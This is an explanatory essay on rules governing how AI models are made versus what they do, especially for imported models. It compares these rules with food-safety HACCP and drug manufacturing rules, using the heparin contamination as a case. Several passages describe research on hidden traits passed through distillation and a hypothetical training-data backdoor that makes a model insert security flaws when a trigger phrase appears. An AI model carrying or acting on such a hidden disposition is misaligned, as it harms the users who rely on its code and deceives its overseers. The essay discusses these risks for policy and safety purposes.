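# Regulating how an AI model was made and regulating what the finished model does

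## Rules about making, rules about the product, and what changes when a model is imported

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running a program that works through huge amounts of text and adjusts the numbers a little at a time. A government can regulate the training, for example with rules about where the data came from or how much computing power the developer used, or it can regulate the finished model, for example with tests that the model has to pass.

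A regulator in the same country as the developer can regulate both how a model was made and what it does, since it can send inspectors and demand records. This is harder for an imported model, because the importing country's officials did not observe the training and may have only a copy of the weights or a connection to a server abroad. The rules they can enforce depend on how much they can still find out.

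### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted regulations by whether the government steps in at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work. Their scheme also applies to AI, with slightly different names.

A process rule governs how something is made, so a maker can break it even if the finished product is faultless. US law requires sanitary conditions in meat plants, and a filthy plant breaks that law even if its meat is wholesome. In AI, for example, under *Recital 106* of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models should identify and respect the opt-outs of copyright holders who do not want their works mined for data.

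A product rule governs the properties or behaviour of a finished product, regardless of how it was made. Safety tests for cars and toys are examples. For AI, the Global Network Initiative's *Government Interventions in AI* lists the EU, China and India as requiring watermarks, which identify text or pictures as machine-made.

A management rule requires the maker to plan, document and follow its own system for controlling risk. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require this of meat and poultry processors. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, a processor must work out what could go wrong at each stage, pick the points where it can control the hazard, set a limit for each point and keep records. The department neither chooses the limits nor approves the plan in advance. AI laws contain many duties of this kind, and the Global Network Initiative considers risk management the most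 common element of the regulation of AI development.

Laws often mix the three kinds of rule. The European copyright duty is a management rule in form, because it requires developers to have a policy, but its purpose is to change how they gather data. A developer could write an excellent policy and still copy books whose rights are reserved, and an official who read only the policy would miss the breach.

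### How a developer makes a model, and what each step leaves behind

Few developers publish the details of their training. The K2 Team, a group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, did so in *K2-Horizon* (2026), releasing six models together with 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at different moments. The release is a useful example of the records training can produce.

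The work begins with data such as web pages, code, scientific papers and books. A growing share is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it. About 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the text for the K2-Horizon models' first training run were synthetic. Collecting data can leave a long trail of records, as a lawsuit by three authors against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) recounts how the company downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, some with catalogues of titles and authors, and later spent many millions of dollars on print books, which contractors cut up and scanned. Internal emails recorded the company's reasons. Anthropic held nearly all of this evidence, though the booksellers and scanning contractors knew about their own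 part in the work. The authors got access to the evidence by suing, and even then Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet of what went into its training mixes and later took it back. The judge held the gaps in the record against the company.

Next comes the first large training run, or pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, says it starts from a model with random weights. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This produces a base model, which has general language ability but is not yet much use for practical tasks. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), which studied 14 open projects, calls this the most resource-intensive stage. It is therefore also the hardest to hide physically, because it needs a data centre full of specialised chips for a long time.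 The digital records are easier to lose. According to *K2-Horizon*, the team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but deleted older ones to save space, usually keeping one in every 5,000 steps, and copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. The largest model processed 15.1 trillion tokens, and the run went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, mostly after a sudden jump in the error. In the first of its two phases, 69 per cent of these jumps happened on stretches of training that the team then threw away. Those stretches used chips and electricity and appear in the logs, but they are not part of the history of the final weights.

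Post-training shapes the base model's behaviour with examples, feedback or rewards. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five expert models, in fields such as search and scientific reasoning, by letting each attempt tasks and rewarding the successes. It then merged their weights into one model, which took a few minutes, and finally trained the merged model on demonstrations. The whole stage lasted 13.3 days. Post-training leaves behind practice tasks, scoring programs, example answers and logs, held by the developer and any contractor who supplied material. These records can be incomplete even in an open project; for the smallest K2-Horizon model, one round of reward training has no logged duration.

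Distillation can happen at several of these points. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Developers use it to make smaller and cheaper models or to transfer abilities. The student's developer has the teacher's outputs unless it has deleted them. If the teacher is another company's online service, that company can also have a log of the questions and answers, which is one of the few traces of training that someone other than the developer may hold.

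In the last step, release, the developer uploads the weights to a hosting site or runs the model on its own servers and sells access. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model fill 758 gigabytes. Hosting sites count downloads, and officials can use the counts. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that a month after its release, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek R1, another Chinese model, had at the same age. When a model is offered as a service, the operator has logs of who asked what.

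### Two ways across a border

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model can reach the market through a software library, an application programming interface (API, a connection through which one program sends requests to another), a direct download or a physical copy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts all such routes as placing a model on the EU market, even when the company is outside the EU. Whichever route is used, an inspector either has the weights or can only send requests to the foreign server that holds them.

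The same model can enter a country both as a service run on its developer's servers and as downloadable weights. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its weights later, according to NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, did the same with Kimi K3. American and British government evaluators tested whether Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network, and it succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Once Moonshot had released the weights, others could run the model on their own machines, where any controls on Moonshot's servers would not apply.

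An inspector who has a model's weights can ask it unlimited questions, read its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer), train it further to see what it can be made to do, and keep an unchanged copy as evidence. Specialists call this white-box access, but they disagree about what the term includes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data, the settings and the whole pipeline that produced the model, and covers the case of a developer investigating its own system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes only the weights, activations and architecture, and puts training data, logs and company documents in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access. The difference matters for imports because a downloaded model gives an inspector white-box access only in the narrower sense. The inspector has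 the complete product but not the records of how it was made, unless the developer publishes those too.

With a service, the inspector usually has only black-box access, which means seeing inputs and outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that when a model is tested through its ordinary commercial service, safeguards can hide the model's own capabilities, and limits on the number of requests may leave the inspector with too few results for a statistically sound conclusion. The court in the Anthropic case described such safeguards, finding that users reached Claude only through extra software that filtered inputs and outputs. An operator can also change the model or the filters after the inspection. Deeper access requires the operator's cooperation, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access to the most advanced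 systems still depends on the developer's discretion.

A service has one advantage for the importing country. The operator is still involved, wants to keep its customers, and may have the relevant records, so a regulator can require it to answer questions as a condition of access to the market. The regulator doesn't have this leverage when thousands of people have already copied a model's weights.

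### Two reasons to regulate the making

A government might care how a developer made a model, even if the model passes every test, for two different reasons. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether officials would still object to how the model was made if they had a perfect test of the finished model and it passed.

Regulators sometimes control how a product is made because the process predicts defects that real tests miss. Meat inspectors who rely on sight and smell can hardly detect microbes, so the rules also cover how the plant operates. Distillation experiments by Cloud and colleagues support a similar argument for AI. The researchers told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and trained a student on the result, starting from the same underlying model as the teacher. The student went from naming the owl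 as its favourite animal in 12 per cent of answers to more than 60 per cent. In a more worrying version, the teacher had picked up broadly harmful tendencies from training on insecure program code. Its student, again trained only on filtered numbers, gave harmful answers to harmless questions about 10 per cent of the time. An inspector reading the training data would have found nothing wrong. The researchers conclude that safety evaluations may have to examine where models and data come from, as well as how models behave.

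It is unclear how far that argument reaches. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same or closely matched base models, and according to Nature Asia's press summary, the researchers regard traits such as favourite animals as simplistic. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method. The researchers also found the preference for owls by testing the student's behaviour, because they knew what to ask. An inspector who knew which model was the teacher would know which questions to put to the student. Information about the process is therefore valuable as an aid to testing, and a better test would reduce the need for it.

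In other cases officials would still object after a perfect test, because the process itself is the wrong, as in the Anthropic case. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning purchased books were lawful fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their work. Anthropic nevertheless agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, in a settlement that a judge approved in July 2026, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

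No test of Claude could have established this wrong. Anthropic had pirated at least two books by each of the three authors, and had also bought and scanned print copies of the same books. Because the copies contain the same words, even a test proving that a model had learned from one of these books would not show which copy Anthropic had used, and the judgment depended on that. Anthropic also kept some pirated books in its library without training on them, so no test of a model could have detected them.

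Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, reached a more general version of this conclusion mathematically. They asked how a developer could prove that a model had "unlearned" someone's data. Each training step changes the weights by an average over a small batch of examples, and two different batches can have almost the same average. In theory, a developer could therefore replace the disputed examples with others and get practically the same weights. On this argument, the weights alone cannot prove that a developer left something out, so an auditor has to examine the training procedure. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, replied that a checker who holds the training log can detect existing methods of faking the log. That check requires the log,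 so it doesn't help an importer who has only the weights.

Labour is the simplest case. If a contractor forced people to rate a model's answers, their ratings would train the model exactly as the same ratings from free and well-paid people would, so the weights would not reveal the abuse. The abuse would be just as wrong if the model turned out well.

Many rules are justified both by how a model is made and by what the finished model does. France and Italy have taken legal action over the unauthorised use of personal data in training. A model trained on such data might reveal it to strangers, and testers can check for that. But even if the model never reveals the data, its developer still used it without permission, and a clean test result doesn't resolve that objection. Trade lawyers have long argued over whether a country may refuse goods because of how a foreign producer made them for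 the same reason, since an objection to how a product was made can remain even when the product itself is fine.

Most rules about models concern one or more of five properties. The first is the training data, which covers the text, images and other material used in training and how the developer obtained them. Lineage is a model's descent from earlier models, by distillation, further training, merging or compression. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training conduct is how the developer and its contractors carried out the work, including their safety precautions and treatment of workers. Behaviour is what the finished model does when someone uses it. An inspector can observe behaviour directly, as far as their access allows. The other four are facts about the past, so the inspector has to infer them from the model or get them from someone who kept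 records.

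## Reasons for regulating the process, the product or the developer

A company that trains a model knows far more about the training than any official, who has to spend money to find out. Coglianese and Lazer built their theory of regulation around this kind of gap in knowledge. They assume that a firm can usually work out how to prevent a harm more cheaply than the government can, but has too little reason to do so or to share what it knows. The regulator should choose the kind of rule that reaches a given goal at the lowest total cost, including what firms spend on complying and what the government spends on research, monitoring and enforcement.

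### When each kind of rule works

The choice depends mainly on how much it costs the government to measure the outcome it cares about, and on how much methods vary between firms and from year to year.

When officials can measure the outcome easily, they can use a product rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call a performance standard. For example, they might limit factory emissions and let each firm find the cheapest way to comply. When firms work in much the same way and their methods change slowly, officials can study those methods and require a safe one. Coglianese and Lazer call this process rule "technology-based" regulation. The case for a management rule is strongest when outcomes are hard to measure and firms' methods vary, because officials can then neither check the result nor tell firms how to achieve it.

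| | Firms' methods are similar and stable | Firms' methods differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Government can measure the outcome cheaply** | Process rule or product rule | Product rule |
| **Government cannot measure the outcome cheaply** | Process rule | Management rule |

Officials can sometimes infer an outcome instead of measuring it directly. For example, they can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, such as fuel. A substitute measure is good enough if it closely tracks the real outcome.

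The outcomes in the theory include harms during production, such as injuries to workers, as well as defects in the product. A government can count the injuries in its own factories, so these harms can call for a product or performance rule at home. A country that imports the goods cannot count the injuries by examining the goods at the border.

Management rules can also fail. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less. A state-authorised planner certifies each plan, but the firm doesn't have to carry it out and the public cannot read it. US rules on chemical accidents, which followed the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, are stricter because they require a firm to analyse its hazards, write operating procedures and arrange a compliance audit every three years. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans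 unless the regulator gets them to take the public goal seriously.

Coglianese later applied the theory to AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), they argue that AI mostly calls for management rules, because AI systems differ in design, training and purpose, and all of these change quickly. A fixed process rule can easily fail to prevent the harm it was written for. If a government banned developers from using race as a variable, a model could still learn to discriminate by using postal codes, and the ban might even stop developers from checking for discrimination. Product tests work better for narrow systems, since a regulator can test an AI-assisted car brake the same way as any other brake. A general-purpose model has no single function to test, and in *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), Coglianese and Crum conclude that one-size-fits-all rules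 will not work for it.

The approach Coglianese and Crum prefer requires developers to look for possible harms, act on what they find and keep checking. They cite a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not consistently identify her. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. Coglianese and Crum also cite studies that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in states with planning laws like the one in Massachusetts. They accept that firms may complete the required steps without real effort, so someone has to audit them, and an auditor needs information about the training or operation of the system.

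### Help with cyberattacks, and hidden dispositions

Coglianese and Crum treat AI as a broad class, but some of its harms, such as help with cyberattacks, are much easier to measure than others. For example, evaluators got a usable success rate by testing Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. The rate covers only simulated attacks, but a model that can break into a realistic simulation can probably help someone break into a real network. A low rate is weaker evidence that a model can't help, since an attacker with more time or better tools might get more out of it.

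Developers' methods, however, differ from one another and change over time. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, and o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many leading models at coding. A California bill, vetoed that month, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

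A product rule makes more sense when a model's abilities are easy to measure and the methods for developing it keep changing. A government could set a maximum score on an agreed test, or attach security conditions to any model that exceeds it. For a downloadable model, testers would need to measure what it can do after someone has trained away its refusals. Choosing the maximum is still a political judgment because a restriction on offensive abilities may also weaken useful ones, as Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy*.

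Suppose someone slips text into a model's training data so that the model writes sound code until a certain phrase appears, and then inserts a security flaw. Ball and Ramakrishnan list such attacks among the risks of widely used models, and note that they can happen without the developer's knowledge. A tester who doesn't know the phrase will probably see only sound code, so the government can't easily measure the outcome. The government doesn't know a reliably safe process either. Filtering the training data is the obvious candidate, but the owl experiment showed that a filter can miss what a model will learn.

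The remaining option is a management rule, under which the government could require the developer to record where its data came from, search for hidden behaviour, and let an outsider check that it did both. A few precautions, such as restricting who can edit the training data, may be simple enough to prescribe for every developer.

This result is awkward for a country that imports AI models. Its own testers can measure how much a model helps with cyberattacks, at least if they have the weights, but the country needs a foreign company's plans and records to enforce a management rule against hidden dispositions.

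### Rules on inputs

Most people in the debate agree that AI carries risks but disagree about where the risk lies, which Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, calls the harder question. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, wants governments to focus on inputs, meaning the companies that build models and the control of data, computing power and the models themselves.

Leicht mainly objects that product rules address one harm at a time, although a general model's harms and benefits come from the same abilities. The knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor for children could also make it useful to a criminal. Officials who deal with fraud will want to restrict it for one reason and biosecurity experts for another, and nobody has the job of weighing all the restrictions against the lost benefits. Product rules can also miss harm that many products cause together.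 If smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, a safety review of any one phone or app would have missed it. Leicht admits that a policy aimed at inputs would let through some scams and other crimes that might have been preventable.

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, also favour a focus on inputs, mainly data. They argue that legislators should stop working backward from every harmful thing a model might do. Firms should instead be liable for breaches of the law, so that they have to know what data they used and how to retrain the system to fix the problem. They also criticise process rules that demand too much, such as a draft of the EU AI Act that required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". A developer cannot know that a dataset has no errors without already knowing the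 truth it is supposed to represent, and even a complete dataset goes out of date.

This example supports a common objection to process rules, that they lock in existing methods and target poor proxies for harm. Coglianese and Lazer describe the first problem in older industries, where a firm that must use a certain technology has no incentive to look for a better one. Training compute is one such proxy, and o1-mini showed that it can be a poor guide to what a model can do.

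Defenders can reply that the law uses substitute measures all the time, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, and that officials can update them. The approach of Kretschmer and colleagues avoids more of the problem, because a duty to know one's data doesn't require a particular training method. The objection also doesn't apply when the process is itself wrongful. New training methods don't make a ban on building a library of pirated books obsolete, because the ban isn't a substitute for measuring the model.

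### Rules on outputs and uses

Unlike a product rule, a rule on uses applies to the hospitals, banks and others who use a model, and limits what they may do with it. People who oppose regulating AI development often support rules on uses. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, by the venture capital firm a16z, warns that regulating models will harm start-ups, which a16z invests in. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argues that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams will be able to make them. He would regulate high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. The computer scientist Ion Stoica, a co-founder of several technology companies, objects to rules based on what a model could do, and his headline gives the reason: *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to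 commit crime* (Stoica, 2026).

The best case for this position starts from the fact that a model's abilities do no harm until someone uses them. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that the same skill produces phishing emails and legitimate marketing copy. The company that deploys a model usually knows more about how people use it than the company that trained it, so a rule on uses can stop the phishing without restricting the marketing. Legislators who respond to past harms can also fit the rule to the evidence, instead of having to guess in advance. If officials can measure the result, they can let developers find the cheapest way to achieve it.

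Countries that import AI models have another reason to favor rules on what the finished model does. Local courts have jurisdiction over a bank that uses a foreign model to decide on loans, and officials can check whether the bank's decisions are discriminatory without knowing how the model was trained.

But rules on outcomes can come too late. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention matters most when a harm is fast or irreversible, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or interference in an election. Victims also suffer the harm first and then have to seek compensation, which is hard for those who cannot afford a lawyer. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users can rarely detect a dangerous disposition that arose in training, and may be harmed by it. Leicht points out that product rules do not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

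Rules on uses can also be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined a Texas bill, under consideration until March 2025, that required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on decisions about jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement.

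The objection that product regulation comes too late is weaker against tests before release, since a government can require a model to pass before anyone sells it. Curl and Rozenshtein expect an effective system to combine prevention with responses to harm. But tests before release don't help with a model that the developer never releases, which gives the developer's home country a good reason to regulate more than products. This reason is weaker for an importing country, because it has little power to inspect a foreign company's internal models under any kind of rule.

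### Rules on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law apply to large AI developers as companies, for example to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI models. This approach determines who has to comply but leaves their duties open. Those could range from publishing information about safety tests to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face, and could include process, product and management rules.

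One reason to regulate the developer is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have one model that is very good at acting on its own but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone.

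Regulating the company also spares lawmakers from defining what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a law that required a report for each new one would have to specify which changes make a model new. A company could instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brought a model under regulation.

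Some writers compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a medicine that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. The comparison fits a model that runs on its developer's servers. Downloaded weights are more like the medicine, since the developer's later conduct doesn't change the copies that other people already have.

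A company might try to escape the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators have long experience with such tricks, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an evasion would be obvious. They say they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers.

A foreign developer with no local office is a more basic problem for an importing country. Curl and Rozenshtein note that ordinary legal enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction. Officials may not even be able to check whether a foreign company spends enough to fall under the rules. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that governments can sometimes use control over chips and cloud computing to reach people whom the courts cannot, but only some countries have that control.

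Another option is to put duties on whoever brings the model into the country. Kretschmer and colleagues describe how the EU's proposals covered importers and distributors as well as developers, wherever they were based. A regulator can inspect and fine a local company that sells access to a foreign model, and the company can demand documents from the developer as a condition of doing business. When people download the weights directly from a foreign website, there may be no such company, and the regulator may be able to reach only the model's users.

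## Food and medicines: why testing the finished batch was not enough

Long before they imported AI models, countries imported food and medicines from factories their officials had never seen. The obvious safeguard is to test the finished goods, and for a long time the food industry relied mainly on such tests for quality control. But a tester can examine only a small part of a batch, and a test detects only the kinds of defect its designers had in mind.

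### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a fraction p of the portions in a batch are contaminated, and a tester picks n portions at random. Each portion has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so the probability that all n are clean and the batch passes is (1 − p)^n. The food microbiologist Marcel Zwietering works through examples of this kind (Zwietering (2020), in *Microbiological Testing and Performance of Sampling Plans*). If one portion in ten is contaminated and the tester takes five samples, the batch passes 59 per cent of the time. The table applies the formula to larger samples and rarer contamination.

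| Share of portions contaminated | Passes with 5 samples | 30 samples | 60 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 21% | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 1% | 95% | 74% | 55% | 5% | under 1% |
| 0.1% | over 99% | 97% | 94% | 74% | 5% |

Under the international hygiene code for infant formula, a laboratory tests 60 samples of 25 grams each for Salmonella, and one positive result fails the batch (Zwietering, 2025, *Why do we have so many different types of sampling plans?*). This is the strictest of the 15 standard sampling plans of the International Commission on Microbiological Specifications for Foods (ICMSF). Even so, a batch with 1 per cent of its portions contaminated passes about 55 per cent of the time.

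The number of samples needed depends on how much risk the tester accepts. The convention is 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a batch with the specified contamination rate would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. Excluding a rate of 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 clean samples, and excluding a rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. At 25 grams each, 3,000 samples would use 75 kilograms of infant formula, and a 20,000-kilogram batch that passed could still contain hundreds of contaminated portions.

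A 95 per cent confidence level also does not mean a 95 per cent chance that the batch is safe. That chance depends partly on how often the factory produces bad batches, which officials at a port may not know. According to ICMSF's *Sampling Plans*, they often have little or no information about how a producer processed the food or about the producer's past record.

Zwietering points out that very little of a batch is tested. One plan for infant formula takes 300 grams from 20,000 kilograms. The chance of detecting contamination barely depends on the size of the batch, so sixty random samples reveal about as much about a large batch as about a small one. Testing fails mainly because dangerous contamination can be so rare that the samples are likely to miss it.

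In practice, tests do worse than the formula suggests, because it assumes random samples and perfect detection. Contamination is often local, and laboratory methods are imperfect. If a test detects a contaminated portion with probability s, the batch passes with probability (1 − ps)^n. When s is zero, the batch always passes, no matter how many samples the tester takes. This happened with the blood thinner heparin in 2007 and 2008.

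### Controlling the hazard during production

NASA ran into the sampling problem in the early 1960s, when it needed food that would not make astronauts ill. At first, a team under Paul Lachance tested finished food thoroughly and destroyed batch after batch because of irregularities. According to Food Safety Magazine, manufacturers had to test so much of the food that little was left to eat.

Lachance and Howard Bauman, a microbiologist at the food company Pillsbury, then borrowed a method from spacecraft engineers, who looked for every point where a system could fail. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* describes how this grew into hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), the system that the US Department of Agriculture began to require of meat and poultry processors in 1996. The original version relied on frequent measurements at each point where the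 producer could control a hazard. A later version added a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature.

Ocean Spray's control points for cranberry sauce, for example, include the berry-washing area, the filters and metal detectors that catch foreign objects, the heat treatment and the acidity checks. All the sauce goes through the heat treatment, so the company does not have to rely on sampling to find the one bad jar in a thousand. But it does need to know that the chosen temperature kills the bacteria it is worried about. In Zwietering's outline of food safety, control points therefore have to be validated, and product tests verify that the whole system works.

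HACCP spread slowly. Pillsbury presented it to other companies in 1971. After canned soup caused two deaths from botulism that summer, the canning industry asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulation, and rules for low-acid canned food followed in 1973. The meat and poultry industries lobbied for regulation only after an outbreak of E. coli in 1993. A 2011 law extended similar requirements to the remaining food producers that must register with the FDA, and the last of them had to comply by 2018.

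HACCP is a management rule, so plans can differ even within one company. General Mills makes Honey Nut Cheerios at three plants in North America and has a separate plan for each, because the hazards depend on the production line. HACCP records also let inspectors check whether a plant kept its process under control in the preceding months, whereas before they saw only what was happening on the day of the visit.

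The evidence that HACCP made food safer is suggestive but not strong. Between the early to mid-1990s and the early 2000s, the number of known Salmonella outbreaks in the United States generally rose, while confirmed cases in those outbreaks fell. Jenny Scott, an FDA adviser quoted by NASA, says HACCP's effect is hard to quantify because health officials got better at detecting outbreaks in the same period. Better detection could explain the rise in known outbreaks and, if officials caught outbreaks sooner, some of the fall in cases. Food companies credit HACCP with reducing illness, but a comparison over time cannot separate its effect from other changes.

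Some food scientists distinguish between HACCP as NASA used it and HACCP as a legal requirement. According to *HACCP Is Dead*, published by IFT, an American association of food scientists, the space programme excluded any food that had no adequate control point. Companies that adopted the system for other foods found it safer and cheaper than sampling. Regulators then imposed it on parts of the industry because they distrusted the companies' motives. A legal duty to write a plan doesn't create a reliable control point where none exists. For example, the turkey producer Butterball reduces the risk from raw meat with refrigeration and antimicrobial sprays or dips, but the customer still has to cook the bird.

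### When a sound medicine is legally adulterated

Medicine regulators have the same sampling problem as food regulators. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of two million, because testing destroys the tablets. If 2,000 tablets in the batch were defective, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 90 per cent of the time.

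The FDA therefore requires drug makers to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules about how they run their factories. A company needs suitable raw materials, trained staff, well-maintained equipment, reliable laboratories and a system for investigating anything that goes wrong. Companies can decide for themselves how to meet many of these requirements. The FDA also expects them to keep up with technology, so equipment that was the best available 20 years ago may no longer be good enough. GMP combines process rules with management rules, and it still includes product testing.

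The FDA cites section 501(a)(2)(B) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a drug is "adulterated" if its maker did not follow GMP. This applies even if nothing harmful was added and the drug itself is sound.

Because of this definition, the FDA can act without direct evidence that a drug is defective. It can ask a court to let officials seize the drugs or to order the company to stop breaking the rules, and it can bring criminal cases. But the FDA usually advises patients not to stop taking a medicine made in breach of GMP, since going without it could be more dangerous. It may therefore be better to make the company fix its factory without taking the medicine away from patients.

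Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules exist to keep the product safe. If manufacturers could test every tablet perfectly and cheaply, most of the case for these rules would disappear. A rule against pirated training data is different, because it would still make sense if every model passed every test. But section 501 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act shows that a legislature can attach consequences to a product because of how it was made, without requiring proof of harm in each case.

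### The heparin contamination

Heparin prevents blood clots, and hospitals give it during dialysis and before some kinds of heart surgery. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines. *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a long supply chain. Small workshops in Chinese villages processed the intestines, and dealers called consolidators pooled the crude heparin from many workshops. Other companies refined it into the active ingredient, and drug makers such as Baxter Healthcare turned that into finished medicine. Baxter supplied about half of the heparin in the United States.

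In 2004 Baxter applied to the FDA to switch its source of the active ingredient from a plant in Wisconsin to a new one in China, Changzhou SPL. The Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008), given to the US House of Representatives, explains why the FDA approved the change without inspecting the new plant. An FDA employee picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical" from a computer menu. The employee also entered the correct identification numbers for the application and the plant, but the software did not flag the mismatch. Inspectors had visited Changzhou Pharmaceutical in 2002, when it was making two much simpler drugs, so an official decided that no new inspection was necessary.

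According to Pew's *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012), the Chinese drug regulator probably never supervised the plant either, because China had classified it as a chemical plant. Baxter began receiving heparin from the plant in 2004 but relied on another company's earlier assessment until it did its own audit in 2007.

Disease then killed many of China's pigs, and the price of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. Someone in the supply chain was diluting crude heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is a joint supplement made from animal cartilage, but this chemically modified form acts like heparin. One FDA official told the House staff that the modified substance cost about $20 per kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin. The FDA believes the motive was money, but nobody has identified the culprits.

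The standard tests did not detect the substance because it mimics heparin's activity, the FDA (2008) told reporters. In some samples it made up as much as half of the active ingredient, so even one of those samples contained plenty to find. Testing more samples would not have helped, because the tests could not tell the substance from heparin.

Doctors noticed the problem before laboratory tests detected it. Dialysis patients began to have severe allergic reactions in November 2007, and the FDA received its first report in early January 2008. Within days, health officials suspected Baxter's heparin. Baxter recalled nine batches on 17 January, but the FDA worked with the company to delay a wider recall until the end of February, because a shortage of heparin could also have killed patients. The FDA identified the contaminant on 17 March. By then, at least ten countries had found it in their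 supplies.

The House staff attributed at least 81 deaths and hundreds of severe reactions to the contaminated drug. GAO was more cautious. The FDA had analysed 94 reports of deaths among patients who had received heparin, but could not firmly link any individual death to contaminated heparin. Only 13 of the reports included the batch number, and many of the patients had already been very ill. The link between the contaminant and the outbreak as a whole is much better established. The FDA received reports of 176 adverse events that occurred in February 2008, compared with 13 in February 2007 and 7 in February 2009. Researchers compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had reported none, and found a significant association with Baxter's heparin. Animal studies also connected the contaminant to the reactions.

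The House staff did not claim that an inspection in 2004 would have prevented the disaster. The earliest stored heparin samples that tested positive for the contaminant were from 2006, so an inspector in 2004 could not have found it. An inspection might have revealed other weaknesses, such as the plant's failure to register with the Chinese drug regulator. When the FDA inspected the plant in February 2008, it found that the plant had no adequate system for evaluating its suppliers and could not show that its process removed impurities. Baxter's auditors had visited five months earlier and reached very different conclusions. Even a well-run plant might have accepted the adulterated material if it relied on the standard tests, so a good inspection could have reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

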